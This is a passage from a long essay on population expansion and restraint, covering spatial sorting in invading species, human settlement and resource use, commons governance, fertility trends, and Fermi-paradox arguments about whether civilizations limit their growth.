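The results for plants were different. Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, sowed 14 genetic types of the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana* at one end of rows of pots. In some rows, the plants' own seeds produced each new generation. In the others, the researchers replaced every seedling with one from the original mix. This prevented all evolution, whereas shuffling the beetles had prevented only the sorting. After six generations, the evolving populations had spread 11% farther than the non-evolving ones where the pots stood side by side, though this result was only marginally significant. They had spread three times as far where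 the gaps between pots were twelve times the average distance seeds travel.

Evolution also made the plants' spread more predictable. *Arabidopsis* mostly fertilizes itself, so each type passed on its genes almost unchanged, and Ochocki and Miller suggest that in such a population the fastest type takes over the front. In sexual species the genes keep mixing, so chance can affect the outcome more. On average, evolution still increased the distance or speed of spread in the three experiments, but it could easily reduce them in a single invasion by a sexual species.

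### Settlers in Quebec

People at an expanding frontier can also have more descendants than those behind it. Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues (2011), in *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage*, studied family records of more than a million people from the settlement of Quebec between 1686 and 1960. Women at the front had about 20% higher effective fertility, which counts only children who had children themselves in the population. Scientific American's *Why Pioneers Breed Like Rabbits* reports that they also married about a year earlier on average. A family line that kept a 20% advantage for four generations would have about twice as many descendants as a line in the interior. Most people now living in the Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region can trace their ancestry to settlers at or near the front.

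High fertility also ran in families at the front, but not in the interior. Moreau and colleagues conclude that fertility evolves during this kind of spread. But parents can pass on customs and attitudes as well as genes, and a family tree does not show which of these led the daughters of large families to have many children. The study is evidence that a frontier favors fast reproduction, but it isn't evidence for spatial sorting, because it doesn't show that the settlers at the front had an inherited urge to move.

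The anthropologist Van Arsdale, in *Better to be on the leading edge*, doubts that the result applies to hunter-gatherers, who have fewer resources for raising extra children. This concern is reasonable for the first people to spread around the world, but weaker for farmers with empty land in front of them.

### The costs of being in front

The traits that put an animal at the front of an expansion may harm its health. In cane toads, the traits that help them disperse also cause spinal injuries, and highly dispersive toads die at a higher rate. Shine and colleagues take this as a sign that sorting, rather than an advantage in survival or reproduction, produced the faster toads, though they say the data are not yet good enough to be sure.

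Harmful mutations can also build up at the front, because chance has more influence when only a few individuals start each new settlement. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues think this is why their edge beetles had a lower growth rate. Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues, in *Relaxed Selection During a Recent Human Expansion*, found something similar in Quebec when they compared 51 people whose ancestors had mostly lived at the front with 51 whose ancestors had stayed well behind it. Those with ancestors at the front were twice as likely to carry two copies of certain rare and very harmful variants. The difference had arisen within six to nine generations. It lowered the overall fitness of French Canadians by a fairly small amount, nowhere near enough to stop the expansion.

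Organisms at an expanding front may be poor competitors or good ones. One might expect poor ones because pioneers rarely meet competition, and *Living on the Edge*, a 2026 review, describes fronts as filling up with types that are good at colonizing rather than at competing with their own species. If so, better competitors from behind could replace the pioneers after the front has moved on. But the flour beetles showed no trade-off between colonizing and competing, and the *Arabidopsis* plants at the front became better competitors. Williams and colleagues explain that a population facing a wide gap has to become dense before any of its seeds get across, so competition matters even at the edge.

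Some species can spread only at high density. An animal that needs a mate, or a group for protection, may leave no young if it arrives alone, however far it can travel. Vilk and Meerson (2026), in *Emergent population dynamics of random walkers with cooperative reproduction and spatial selection*, modeled an extreme version of this. When each individual can reproduce alone, the front moves at Fisher's speed, which increases with the dispersal rate, D. When it takes two individuals to reproduce, the speed no longer depends on D. The crowded population behind the front may then keep it moving, so restraint in the interior could slow the advance of such a species.

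### Does the acceleration last?

All three experimental teams think that evolution worked mainly with genetic differences already present among the founders. Such differences eventually run out, after which further acceleration would depend on new mutations. The experiments lasted no more than ten generations, so they don't show how long this takes.

Recent work on wild populations suggests that the acceleration will be uneven. *The spread of non‐native species*, a 2025 review, describes real invasions as moving in pulses and jumps, sometimes slowing and sometimes accelerating. *Local Adaptation Is Highest in Populations With Stable Long‐Term Growth* found that fast-growing wild populations were less well adapted to their local conditions, and suggests that evolution may slow a spreading species down. That inference rests only on differences between populations, but it runs against most of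 the theory and the laboratory results. Other field evidence fits spatial sorting better. *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion* found that, in a beetle species invading the sub-Antarctic Kerguelen islands, individuals at the front were larger and travelled farther than those in the founding population. A population of intermediate age had intermediate values.

The toads may already have stopped accelerating. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* gives their current speed as 40 to 50 kilometers a year, below the earlier maximum of 60, and mentions that the front sometimes retreats in poor habitat. The two figures may not be comparable, since the maximum is a peak in a single region. But in the cooler southeast, the toads never accelerated much and advance by less than 10 kilometers a year.

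Even if the acceleration stops, the animals in front can still be the ones most inclined to spread. Suppose the foxes in the earlier example live in a valley where restraint is stable, and a few inherit a tendency to wander. If the next valley is empty, the wanderers will settle it first and breed with one another there, without any influence from the foxes that stayed home. The least restrained foxes therefore tend to lead the spread into new territory, though they need not have the largest litters, as the beetles show. This requires a heritable tendency to disperse and empty territory within reach. In Hawaii, where cane toads had little vacant habitat to spread into and long journeys over dry ground were risky, they have remained as sedentary as their ancestors.

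## Have human societies limited their own growth?

For most of the last 70,000 years, humans have had empty territory within reach, and they have now settled every kind of land habitat. Hill, Barton and Hurtado (2009) estimate in *The Emergence of Human Uniqueness* that humans together weigh about eight times as much as all wild land vertebrates. Hart's case for expansion relied on this record of growth, but human history also includes villages that rationed a pasture for centuries, and birth rates have fallen in most of the world over the last sixty years.

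### Hunters without equal

In Scientific American's *How Homo sapiens Became the Ultimate Invasive Species*, the archaeologist Curtis Marean argues that only one of several human species spread over the whole planet because it had both an inborn readiness to cooperate with non-relatives and projectile weapons, which kill from a safe distance. Such cooperation meant that twenty bands of 25 hunters could act together as a tribe of 500. On the South African coast, Marean's team found stone points about 71,000 years old that were too small to use by hand, so their makers must have mounted them on something they could throw or shoot. People then left Africa, reaching Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Americas by about 14,000 years ago.

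The dates fit Marean's account, but bones and stone points cannot show that the cooperation was inborn. If he is right, the tendency to cooperate with unrelated people that made humans good at taking territory could also help them leave some of it alone, because rules for sharing a pasture require the same cooperation. He writes that culture can override even the strongest instincts.

Large animals tended to die out after people arrived. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to AD 1000. Most of Australia's losses came 60,000 to 40,000 years ago, and those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its large animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. A change in global climate would not explain such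 scattered dates. Earlier ice ages were also at least as severe, yet elephants and their relatives survived them in Europe and North America.

The main dissent concerns North America. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) estimates how many large animals and people were alive from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in each period. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, animal numbers fell when temperatures fell and showed no relation to human numbers. Archaeologists have also found few sites where people killed these animals. Critics answered that no accurate measure of population exists for this period. Stewart and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Reply to*. A simulation in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* supports the critics' caution. The first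 settlers are few and leave little behind, so archaeologists' dates for the arrival of people tend to be further off than their dates for the extinction of an animal species.

Surviving species provide a separate test. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman and colleagues, 2023) used the genomes of 139 living species to estimate their past population sizes. It found that 91% had declined, with the largest species declining most. The spread of humans explained the timing better than climate did. People were probably the main cause of the losses worldwide, even if climate contributed in North America.

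The hunters may not have known they were driving animals to extinction. Suppose a mammoth population can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters kill 6%. The population then shrinks by about 1% a year and takes about 70 years to halve, which is too slow for any one hunter to notice much. The extinctions are therefore evidence that nothing stopped these hunters in time, but not that they foresaw the outcome and kept hunting anyway.

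Modern hunters and fishers do have the figures. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that predators kill in a year, and found that humans kill adult prey at up to 14 times the typical rate of other predators. The difference is largest at sea. Darimont told The World (2015) that natural predators take about 1% of adult fish by weight each year, while fisheries take about 14%. On land, people kill large carnivores at 9.2 times the rate other predators do, according to Hakai Magazine's *Humans Kill 14 Times More Adult Fish Than Wild Predators*.

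Killing adult prey removes the animals that breed, whereas most predators eat mainly the young, many of which would have died anyway. The University of Victoria's *Are humans unsustainable 'super predators'?* describes a lake off the coast of British Columbia where 22 species of predator together took no more than 2% of the adult fish, while nearby fisheries took half or more of the adult salmon.

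These figures describe modern economies as much as human nature. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, found that people now use 14,663 vertebrate species, nearly a third of those examined, and that only about 55% of these are killed for food. They cite a survey of subsistence hunters that identified just 504 prey species. Trawlers, refrigeration and the pet trade account for much of the difference. Finding out whether subsistence hunters hold back requires observing them as they hunt.

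### Conservation or low demand?

In the 1980s and 1990s, many writers portrayed small hunting and farming societies as natural conservationists, mainly because their forests were still full of animals. Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, object that forests may also stay full because people are few, want little, or lack the tools to take more. They therefore count a practice as conservation only if it prevents or reduces damage to the resource and is designed to do so. The design need not be conscious. A taboo would qualify if it had spread because the groups that kept it outlasted the groups that did not.

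The anthropologist Michael Alvard looked for such a practice among the Piro, who hunt in the Peruvian Amazon. He started from foraging theory, which assumes that hunters try to get as much meat per hour as they can. Suppose a hunter who keeps walking finds on average one kilogram of meat an hour, and he comes across a monkey that would take an hour to kill and yield eight kilograms. Foraging theory predicts that he will shoot it. A conservationist would let it go if its species breeds slowly and is becoming scarce. *Testing the “ecologically noble savage” hypothesis* (Alvard 1993) found that Piro hunters showed no restraint toward the species most vulnerable to overhunting and chose their prey as foraging theory predicts. *Conservation by native peoples* (Alvard 1994) adds that the area around the village was already depleted of prey.

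The neighboring Machiguenga show how low demand can look like restraint. Alvard's *Shotguns and sustainable hunting in the neotropics* describes a Piro village of 250 people that hunted with shotguns and was growing by 4.7% a year. The Machiguenga village had 100 people, hunted with bows, and was growing by 1.2% a year. At these rates, the Piro village would double in about 15 years and the Machiguenga village in about 58. Finding more monkeys near the Machiguenga would not show that they had greater self-control, because fewer hunters with weaker weapons would leave more monkeys anyway.

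Many reported cases of conservation fail one of the two tests. The Kayapó of Brazil leave some honey in a wild hive to placate a deity, which might help the bees recover. But they fell the tree to reach the hive, which leaves the damaged hive exposed to predators on the ground. Smith and Wishnie find a stronger case among the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en of the Pacific Northwest, whose chiefs regulated the hunting of mountain goats. The goats breed slowly, the groups defended their hunting grounds against outsiders, and nothing could replace goat wool. Even in this case, there is no quantitative evidence that the rule protected the goats.

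*Fishes and Loaves* challenges the conclusion that conservation is rare among foragers. It describes two areas of North America where people harvested animals for a very long time without depleting them. It argues that these sustainable harvests should count as some evidence for conservation, since scholars would readily have taken unsustainable ones as evidence against it. They are weaker evidence, however, because low demand could also have left animals plentiful, whereas depletion shows that any attempt at conservation failed. Diet can also limit depletion without any attempt at conservation. Computer models of North Pacific food webs in *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers* lost about eight of 41 species when a newcomer fed heavily on half of its possible prey, and about four when it fed heavily on none.

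People also need the future benefit of conservation to be worth the wait. Suppose a company owns a stock of whales worth $100 million that grows by 3% a year. Harvesting only the growth earns $3 million a year, while killing all the whales at once and investing the money at 5% earns $5 million a year. Slow-growing resources such as whales and redwoods are therefore especially at risk. Smith and Wishnie argue that subsistence hunters face a similar choice, since a monkey spared today may die or feed somebody else. They expect conservation where a small, stable group controls a resource that renews itself quickly, but not where people can easily move on to new land, which is the situation at any expanding frontier.

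### The commons that lasted

The herders in the earlier example overgrazed their pasture because nobody could stop them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), which contributed to her Nobel prize in economics, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of communities that could prevent such overuse. In one of them, the Swiss village of Törbel adopted a rule in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from private meadows, and a family could not easily produce more of it, so the rule limited how much each family used the shared pasture. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half of the fine, which gave him a reason to enforce it.

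Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with failed ones and drew out eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and those who gain more from the resource contribute more to its upkeep.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are themselves users or answer to them.
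5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offenses.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
8. For large resources, small groups manage their own parts within a larger organization.

The fishing village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka shows what happens when the first principle fails. Its people took turns with their nets under a careful system that gave everyone a fair share of the best times and places. But the system did not limit the number of nets, and the villagers did not manage to do so either. New nets kept entering until there were far more than the fishery could pay for.

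Ostrom's cases clearly pass the design test, because a written limit on cows is deliberate. The herders also seem to have been as self-interested as anyone else. Smith and Wishnie note that successful arrangements nearly always have monitoring and penalties, which people who naturally put the group first would not need. They add that informal monitoring becomes ineffective as a group grows, and that outside governments and commercial buyers have destroyed many small commons. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the eight principles well supported, though mostly for resources that a local community could manage.

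Törbel's pasture could feed only a limited number of families, however fair the rule. Ostrom reports that late marriage, long gaps between births, emigration and the large number of unmarried adults all kept the village's population down. Emigration moved some of the growth elsewhere, which not every community can do.

### Tikopia and Rapa Nui

Tikopia covers about five square kilometers in the southwest Pacific, far from any large island. The anthropologist Raymond Firth found about 1,200 people living there in 1929 and described in *We, the Tikopia* (1936) how they limited their numbers. Couples practiced withdrawal, abortion and sometimes infanticide. Younger sons often stayed unmarried to avoid dividing the family's land, and some young men set out on sea voyages from which few returned. Islanders, who faced strong social pressure to limit their numbers, told Firth that a family's size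 should match its orchards, because children without enough land would steal.

Missionaries and the colonial government suppressed several of these practices, and by 1952 the island's population had grown to about 1,750, which is evidence that the practices had limited it. Cyclones then destroyed much of the food supply, and famine followed. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond writes that the chiefs later set a limit of 1,115 residents, with the rest living elsewhere.

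The Tikopians developed their restraint over time. The archaeologists Patrick Kirch and Douglas Yen found that the first settlers, almost 3,000 years ago, depleted the island's wild birds and shellfish. Their descendants came to depend on carefully tended orchards, and around 1600 they killed all their pigs, which ate crops that people needed. They restrained themselves because they had nowhere left to expand on the island. The restraint was also harsh. According to tradition, rivals killed whole groups or drove them out to sea, though driving out neighbors to get their land is different from taking less.

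Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, has long been cited as a society that failed to limit its growth. In the account that Diamond made famous, its people cut down the forest, outgrew their food supply and suffered war and starvation before the first Europeans arrived in 1722. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tested this account by sequencing the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. If a population shrinks to a remnant, its descendants share more of their recent ancestors and so have longer stretches of identical DNA. The genomes fitted a small founding population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and disease killed or removed most of the islanders. They did not match simulated populations that collapsed in the 1600s.

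Fifteen genomes may be too few to reveal a mild decline, but they are strong evidence against the loss of most of the population. In a second study from the same year, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the stone-covered gardens where the islanders grew sweet potatoes, and found far fewer than earlier surveys had reported. They estimated that the island could have fed about 3,000 people, which is roughly as many as European visitors found and too few for the population to have collapsed from 15,000.

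The islanders did lose their forest, partly because rats ate the palm seeds. Rapa Nui can no longer be cited as proof that people without restraint destroy themselves, but neither study found evidence that the islanders deliberately limited their numbers, as the people of Tikopia did.

### Fewer children, more energy

For most of history, the world's population grew faster the larger it became. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a simple law to this trend,

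dN/dt = kN²

where N is the number of people and k is about 5 × 10⁻¹² per person per year. The growth rate per head is kN, so it doubles whenever the population does, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population becomes infinite after 1/(kN) years. With 3.7 billion people in the early 1970s, that gave about 54 years. As Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, recount, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner put the date at 2026.

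The world now has a little over 8 billion people, and population growth has slowed to under 1% a year. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women had about 2.3 children on average, compared with 3.3 in 1990 and about five in the 1960s. More than half of countries were below 2.1, the level at which a population with low child mortality replaces itself. South Korea's average fell to 0.72 in 2023. The UN projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100.

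Birth rates fell furthest in countries with plenty of food, as fewer children died, contraception spread, women spent longer in education and paid work, and children became more expensive to raise. Famine did not cause the decline. Most modern people could use their wealth to raise more surviving children but don't, and in this respect they differ sharply from the hares with thick coats.

Whether this counts as restraint depends on what one measures. Parents who stop at two children although they could feed five resemble the fishers who go home once they have eaten. But few of them do it to leave more for others, so small families would fail Smith and Wishnie's design test. People have not restrained their resource use. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that the world's energy use grew by about 2.6% a year between 1850 and 2015, while the population grew by a little over 1%. From 1975 to 2015, energy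 use grew by 2.0% a year and population by about 1.5%, so the average person's energy use rose by roughly a fifth. Part of what parents save by having fewer children goes into larger homes and longer journeys. If a country's population shrinks by 0.5% a year while each person's energy use grows by 1.5%, its total use still rises by about 1% a year.

### Will large families take over?

Low birth rates may also be temporary, because people from larger families make up more of the next generation and tend to have more children themselves. Suppose half the women in a country have one child and the other half have three. The average is two, but three quarters of the children grow up in the larger families. If daughters had exactly as many children as their mothers, the next generation would average 2.5. In reality, children resemble their parents much less closely than that. With a heritability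 of 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the difference passes to the next generation, the average would rise from 2 to 2.1.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this effect into population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The UN's method assumed that once a country had completed the change to small families, its birth rate would settle around a constant long-term level. Collins and Page instead modelled fertility as partly heritable. In their projections, birth rates tended to recover as people from large families became a larger share of the population, and the world's population grew beyond the UN's forecast. Hanson makes the same argument about empty niches, but with the few who try something new instead of parents who want many children.

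The effect is easiest to see in a group that stays separate from the rest of the population. A group that starts at 1% of a population is outnumbered 99 to 1. If it grows continuously at 3% a year relative to everyone else, it equals the rest in number after ln(99)/0.03 years, or about 153. Some real groups grow about this fast. The Amish of North America, a religious community with six or seven children per family, have doubled roughly every twenty years and now number about 400,000.

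The calculation assumes that nobody leaves. If 1% of the group's members leave each year and adopt the habits of the majority, the group grows more slowly and the rest gain people, so catching up takes about 264 years. If 1.5% leave each year, the group never quite catches up. At 2%, it levels off at half the size of the rest, or a third of the population, however long it keeps its high birth rate. Among the Amish, about 85% of children stay, so a couple with six children has about five who remain in the community, which is still ample for fast growth. Departures can in principle stop a group from overtaking the rest, but far too few Amish leave for that to happen.

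People who leave give up any custom of having large families, but they take their genes with them. If the large families are due partly to an inherited wish for children, leaving spreads that wish through the majority. Collins and Page's argument depends on this inheritance, and the evidence for it is mixed. A study of Danish twins by Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues (1999) found genetic influences on family size, but their strength differed between generations and between men and women, so genes that favor large families in one setting may have little effect in another.

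Culture has also changed far faster than this kind of selection could. The world's average fertility fell by more than half in about two generations, while selection in the example above added a tenth of a child per generation. Quebec's women, many of them descended from the prolific settlers, went from about four children each in the 1950s to fewer than 1.5 in the 1980s. The Hutterites, another separate religious community, had about ten children per woman in the early twentieth century and about half as many by the century's end. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows formally that a population can shrink even when children resemble their parents, if too few of them keep the habit of having large families or if even the large families fall below replacement.

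These replies make a takeover within the next century unlikely. They are less convincing over a thousand years, because a takeover would need only one group whose children stayed in it and whose birth rate stayed high, and some people's free choice to have few children doesn't stop others from having more. Mullan and Haqq-Misra cite a similar warning that "renegade" groups can make a forecast wrong within a few generations, even if they grow only slightly faster than the rest.

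### Restraint by states

A state can impose a limit on people who would choose otherwise. From 1980 to 2015, China allowed most urban couples only one child and enforced the limit with heavy fines, job losses and, in many places, forced abortion and sterilization. It is the largest deliberate attempt to limit population growth. It is unclear how much the policy lowered the birth rate, which had already fallen from nearly six children per woman to under three in the 1970s. The birth rate has stayed very low since the government began to encourage births.

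States have limited their territory too. In 1635 the Japanese government forbade its subjects to travel abroad, on pain of death, and kept up the ban for more than two centuries. It wanted to control trade and keep out Christianity, not to conserve resources, but the ban stopped overseas settlement by a people who had been trading and founding communities across Southeast Asia. Because Japan was a group of islands, officials could enforce the ban by watching the ports. Britain had no such advantage when it forbade its North American colonists in 1763 to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. Settlers crossed anyway, and the army was too small to keep them out for long.

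No world government enforces agreements between states. The most successful such agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out nearly all of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members could restrict trade with countries that did not join, and manufacturers soon had affordable substitutes. Whales have been harder to protect. The International Whaling Commission agreed to halt commercial whaling only in 1982, after hunters had reduced several species to a small fraction of their former numbers. Norway objected and still hunts whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

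Antarctica looks like the best example of restraint over territory. The treaty of 1959 froze all claims to it, and a later agreement banned mining. But extracting minerals from under the ice would probably lose money, so low demand explains the result about as well as restraint does, as with the Machiguenga. The same doubt applies to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, because the states that promised not to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies could not yet occupy them.

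Human societies have shown restraint far more often because rules required it than because people were inclined to it. The clearest cases are pastures, fisheries and small islands, where people could see what their neighbors took and punish those who took too much. States have enforced limits on millions of people, mostly by coercion and within borders they could guard. Worldwide agreements have worked for particular substances with cheap substitutes, but none has capped humanity's total energy use. The fall in birth rates is the one large case of restraint without enforcement, and it limits population only as long as people keep wanting small families. Rules have been weakest where people could move beyond the reach of enforcement, as the settlers west of the Appalachians did.

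## Would only civilizations that restrain themselves last?

Restraint could be rare among young civilizations and still be universal among old ones, if those without it die out. The t gene can make groups of house mice sterile, and when those groups die out, their copies of the gene disappear too. Aggressive or wasteful civilizations might likewise die out, leaving only restrained ones in the Galaxy. Writers who hold this view disagree about what destroys the unrestrained civilizations.

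### How expansion might destroy a civilization

Carl Sagan and William Newman blamed weapons. Their argument, which they published in 1983 in reply to Tipler, runs roughly as follows:

1. A society advanced enough to colonize the Galaxy will first have had weapons that could destroy it.
2. Societies that fight over territory will use these weapons on themselves before they have settled many stars.
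3. So the societies that last are those that have learned to control their aggression, and they will not set out to conquer the Galaxy.

The conclusion equates aggression with expansion. A civilization could give up war and still settle uninhabited worlds, so learning to live in peace would not by itself stop it from expanding.

Sagan and Newman also thought long life would lead to restraint. *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (Centauri Dreams, 2017) quotes their reasoning that beings who hardly ever die must limit births strictly, and that they risk more by boarding a starship than by staying home. If caution is partly inherited, the bold die off and leave a civilization with "a profound commitment to stasis". But Sagan and Newman assumed the bold and the cautious start out reproducing equally fast. Settlers on an empty planet would have no need to limit births, so the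 bold could die more often and still leave more descendants, as the women at Quebec's frontier did.

The astronomer Michael Papagiannis pointed to shortage instead. In 1984 he assumed that every civilization inherits a drive for material growth, that this growth runs into limits, and that only civilizations that turn to non-material goals survive the crisis. He concluded that the Galaxy's old civilizations would be stable and have little interest in acquiring more. Simple arithmetic supports his premise that growth runs into limits. If a civilization's energy use grew by only 0.01% a year, it would multiply by about 10⁴³ in a million years. A civilization that started from humanity's present use would then need far more energy than all the stars in the observable universe give off.

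Papagiannis thought carrying resources between stars was unrealistic. If that is right, a home world would have to manage with its own resources, but emigrants could use whatever they found on arrival.

Haqq-Misra and Baum argue more cautiously that fast-growing civilizations must slow down or collapse, which they call the sustainability solution. They also assume that a fast-growing civilization that lasted would have reached us, and that we would have noticed it. Because we have seen none, they conclude only that no fast-growing civilization has lasted. Slow-growing ones may exist but not have reached us yet.

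Growth on a single planet has limits. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, point out that human energy use had doubled in 30 years. If it kept doubling at that rate, in about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless the energy came from sunlight, the waste heat would by then have warmed the planet by about 50 °C.

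It is less clear what happens when a civilization reaches such a limit. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island as an example of collapse, but newer evidence from the islanders' genomes contradicts this. They also acknowledge that a civilization might grow safely until it has filled its solar system, and that humanity could still colonize space if it grew slowly.

### Burnout or stability

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a mechanism for the collapse, which they take from research on cities:

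1. People in larger cities have more contacts, so a city's output and energy use grow faster than its population.
2. This kind of growth heads toward infinite demand in a finite time. A city can avoid disaster only by innovating, and it has to do so at ever shorter intervals.
3. Worldwide communication turns a whole civilization into something like one city.
4. Sooner or later, an innovation comes too late and the civilization collapses, unless it has seen the danger and chosen stability over growth.

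Wong and Bartlett call the collapse "burnout" and the choice of stability an "awakening". Only an awakening would be restraint, but they conclude that no civilization fills a galaxy either way, because the growing ones collapse and the stable ones no longer want to expand.

The mathematics resembles von Foerster's law of population growth. If N is the population, a city's growth follows

dN/dt = aN^β − bN

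where a and b are constants that depend on how many resources people produce and need. The exponent β is about 1.2 for many social and economic measures, so a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much. The time between necessary innovations is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). If a city of one million had to innovate every 40 years, a single world city of eight billion with the same constants would have to do so about every seven years.

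Under these equations, a civilization could in theory avoid burnout and grow forever by meeting every deadline, as long as β is below 2. Wong and Bartlett expect it to miss one eventually, because the deadlines come faster while wars, disasters and misinformation make innovation less reliable. They suggest that β might exceed 2 if machines came to do most of the communicating. The intervals between deadlines would then shrink so quickly that growth would have to end by a fixed date.

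Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object to applying data on cities to entire civilizations. Even cities vary, since crime grows faster than population in American cities but more slowly in Indian ones, where the exponent is about 0.87. Governments can also learn from crises elsewhere. Wong and Bartlett list Babylon and Angkor among the cities that collapsed, but in both cases neighboring states took over much of what the city's people had built or known. Jackson and Criado-Perez add that they need to show only that some civilizations escape burnout, not that most do.

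Wong and Bartlett admit that they have no evidence yet for their hypothesis, and that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth. Recent human history only partly fits the hypothesis. Population growth has slowed without a collapse or any collective decision, while energy use has kept rising. Distance is another problem. People on one planet can exchange messages in a fraction of a second, but a colony four light-years away would wait eight years for a reply. Such a colony could hardly belong to the same city, so burnout at home would not necessarily spread to it.

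### The light cage

An expanding civilization cannot escape the limits on exponential growth by taking in more stars. Suppose its territory is a sphere whose edge moves outward at the speed of light, c. After t years the volume is

V = (4/3)πc³t³

and the volume grows each year by the fraction

(dV/dt)/V = 3/t

After 100 years the sphere's volume is growing by 3% a year, and after 300 years by 1%. If the civilization's use of resources grows by 1% a year, it outpaces the growth in territory from then on. Between years 300 and 600, the volume increases eightfold but the use of resources increases about twentyfold. Slower ships give a smaller sphere with the same percentage growth, since the speed cancels out. In the Milky Way the limit soon becomes stricter, because the Galaxy is a thin disk. Once the territory reaches the top and bottom of the disk, it can grow only sideways, and its growth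 rate after t years falls from 3/t to 2/t.

According to Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021), if human energy use grew by 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in about 3,000 years and the Galaxy's in about 5,000. In 5,000 years, even a ship travelling at light speed could cover only a small part of the Galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years across.

In 2002 Colin McInnes called this the light cage limit, and argued that a civilization that hit it would either collapse or agree to stop growing. But the limit applies to the percentage rate of growth, and territory can keep expanding forever at a falling percentage. In year 3,000 the sphere grows by 0.1%, but it adds a hundred times as much space that year as it did in year 300. The people deep inside would have to stop increasing their use of resources, but because of shortage rather than restraint. Settlers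 at the edge would still have empty systems ahead of them.

This objection does not refute Hart's calculation. Haqq-Misra and Baum quote his description of a frontier moving at a tenth of light speed as an example of exponential growth. But the territory behind a frontier moving at constant speed grows with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. Hart's colonists could therefore cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years even if every settled world kept its population constant.

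### Why one exception is enough

Wright and colleagues accept that a civilization confined to one planet may well destroy itself. If the risk in each century stays the same or rises, it will eventually do so. But they argue that this danger mostly ends with the first self-sufficient colony. Settlers on Mars could survive a nuclear war on Earth, and settlers at another star could survive a war that ruined the whole Solar System. Self-destruction therefore explains the silence only if every civilization destroys itself before it founds such colonies.

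Civilizations that never learn to live sustainably could still spread. Suppose every colony ruins its planet after 5,000 years but founds two others first. After 100,000 years, about a million worlds are in ruins and another million are inhabited. The number of living colonies tends to grow as long as empty worlds are within reach and each colony founds more than one successful colony before it dies.

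Wright and colleagues compare interstellar settlement to the first human migrations out of Africa. A tribe could exhaust its land, but the population kept growing because new tribes settled further on. A collapse also could not easily spread between stars, because colonies would be too far apart to share an economy or a ruler.

Living sustainably at home would not stop a civilization from sending out colony ships either. Haqq-Misra and Baum link migration to crowding and shortage, which might give a stable civilization less reason to leave, but ships would barely relieve crowding anyway. If a planet of ten billion people grew by 1% a year, 27 ships carrying 10,000 people each would have to leave every day just to keep its population constant. Wright and colleagues expect small groups to leave for other reasons, as Europeans did when they founded colonies in America and Australia. A sustainable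 civilization would also last longer and so have more time to send out ships.

A civilization could fill the Galaxy by launching very few ships. In one calculation, Wright and colleagues assume that ships travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, that each colony launches one every 10,000 years, and that the technology never improves. The stars move about as fast as these ships, so new stars keep drifting within reach of the colonies, which spread throughout the Galaxy within 100 million to a billion years, or at most about a tenth of its age. Centauri Dreams describes a later simulation by Wright and others in which very slow ships also fill a galaxy.

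This makes it hard to explain the silence by slow growth alone. If a civilization began to spread from one edge of the Galaxy five billion years ago and still hasn't reached the other, its frontier has advanced at an average of less than 6 kilometers a second. The Voyager 1 probe travels almost three times as fast.

### When more resources bring little benefit

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Daniel Vallstrom (2026) develops an argument he first published in 2024 that civilizations might choose not to expand for reasons other than disaster. He doubts that war or unsustainable growth explains why we see no sign of them, since both are failures of cooperation and he thinks evolution favors beings who overcome such failures.

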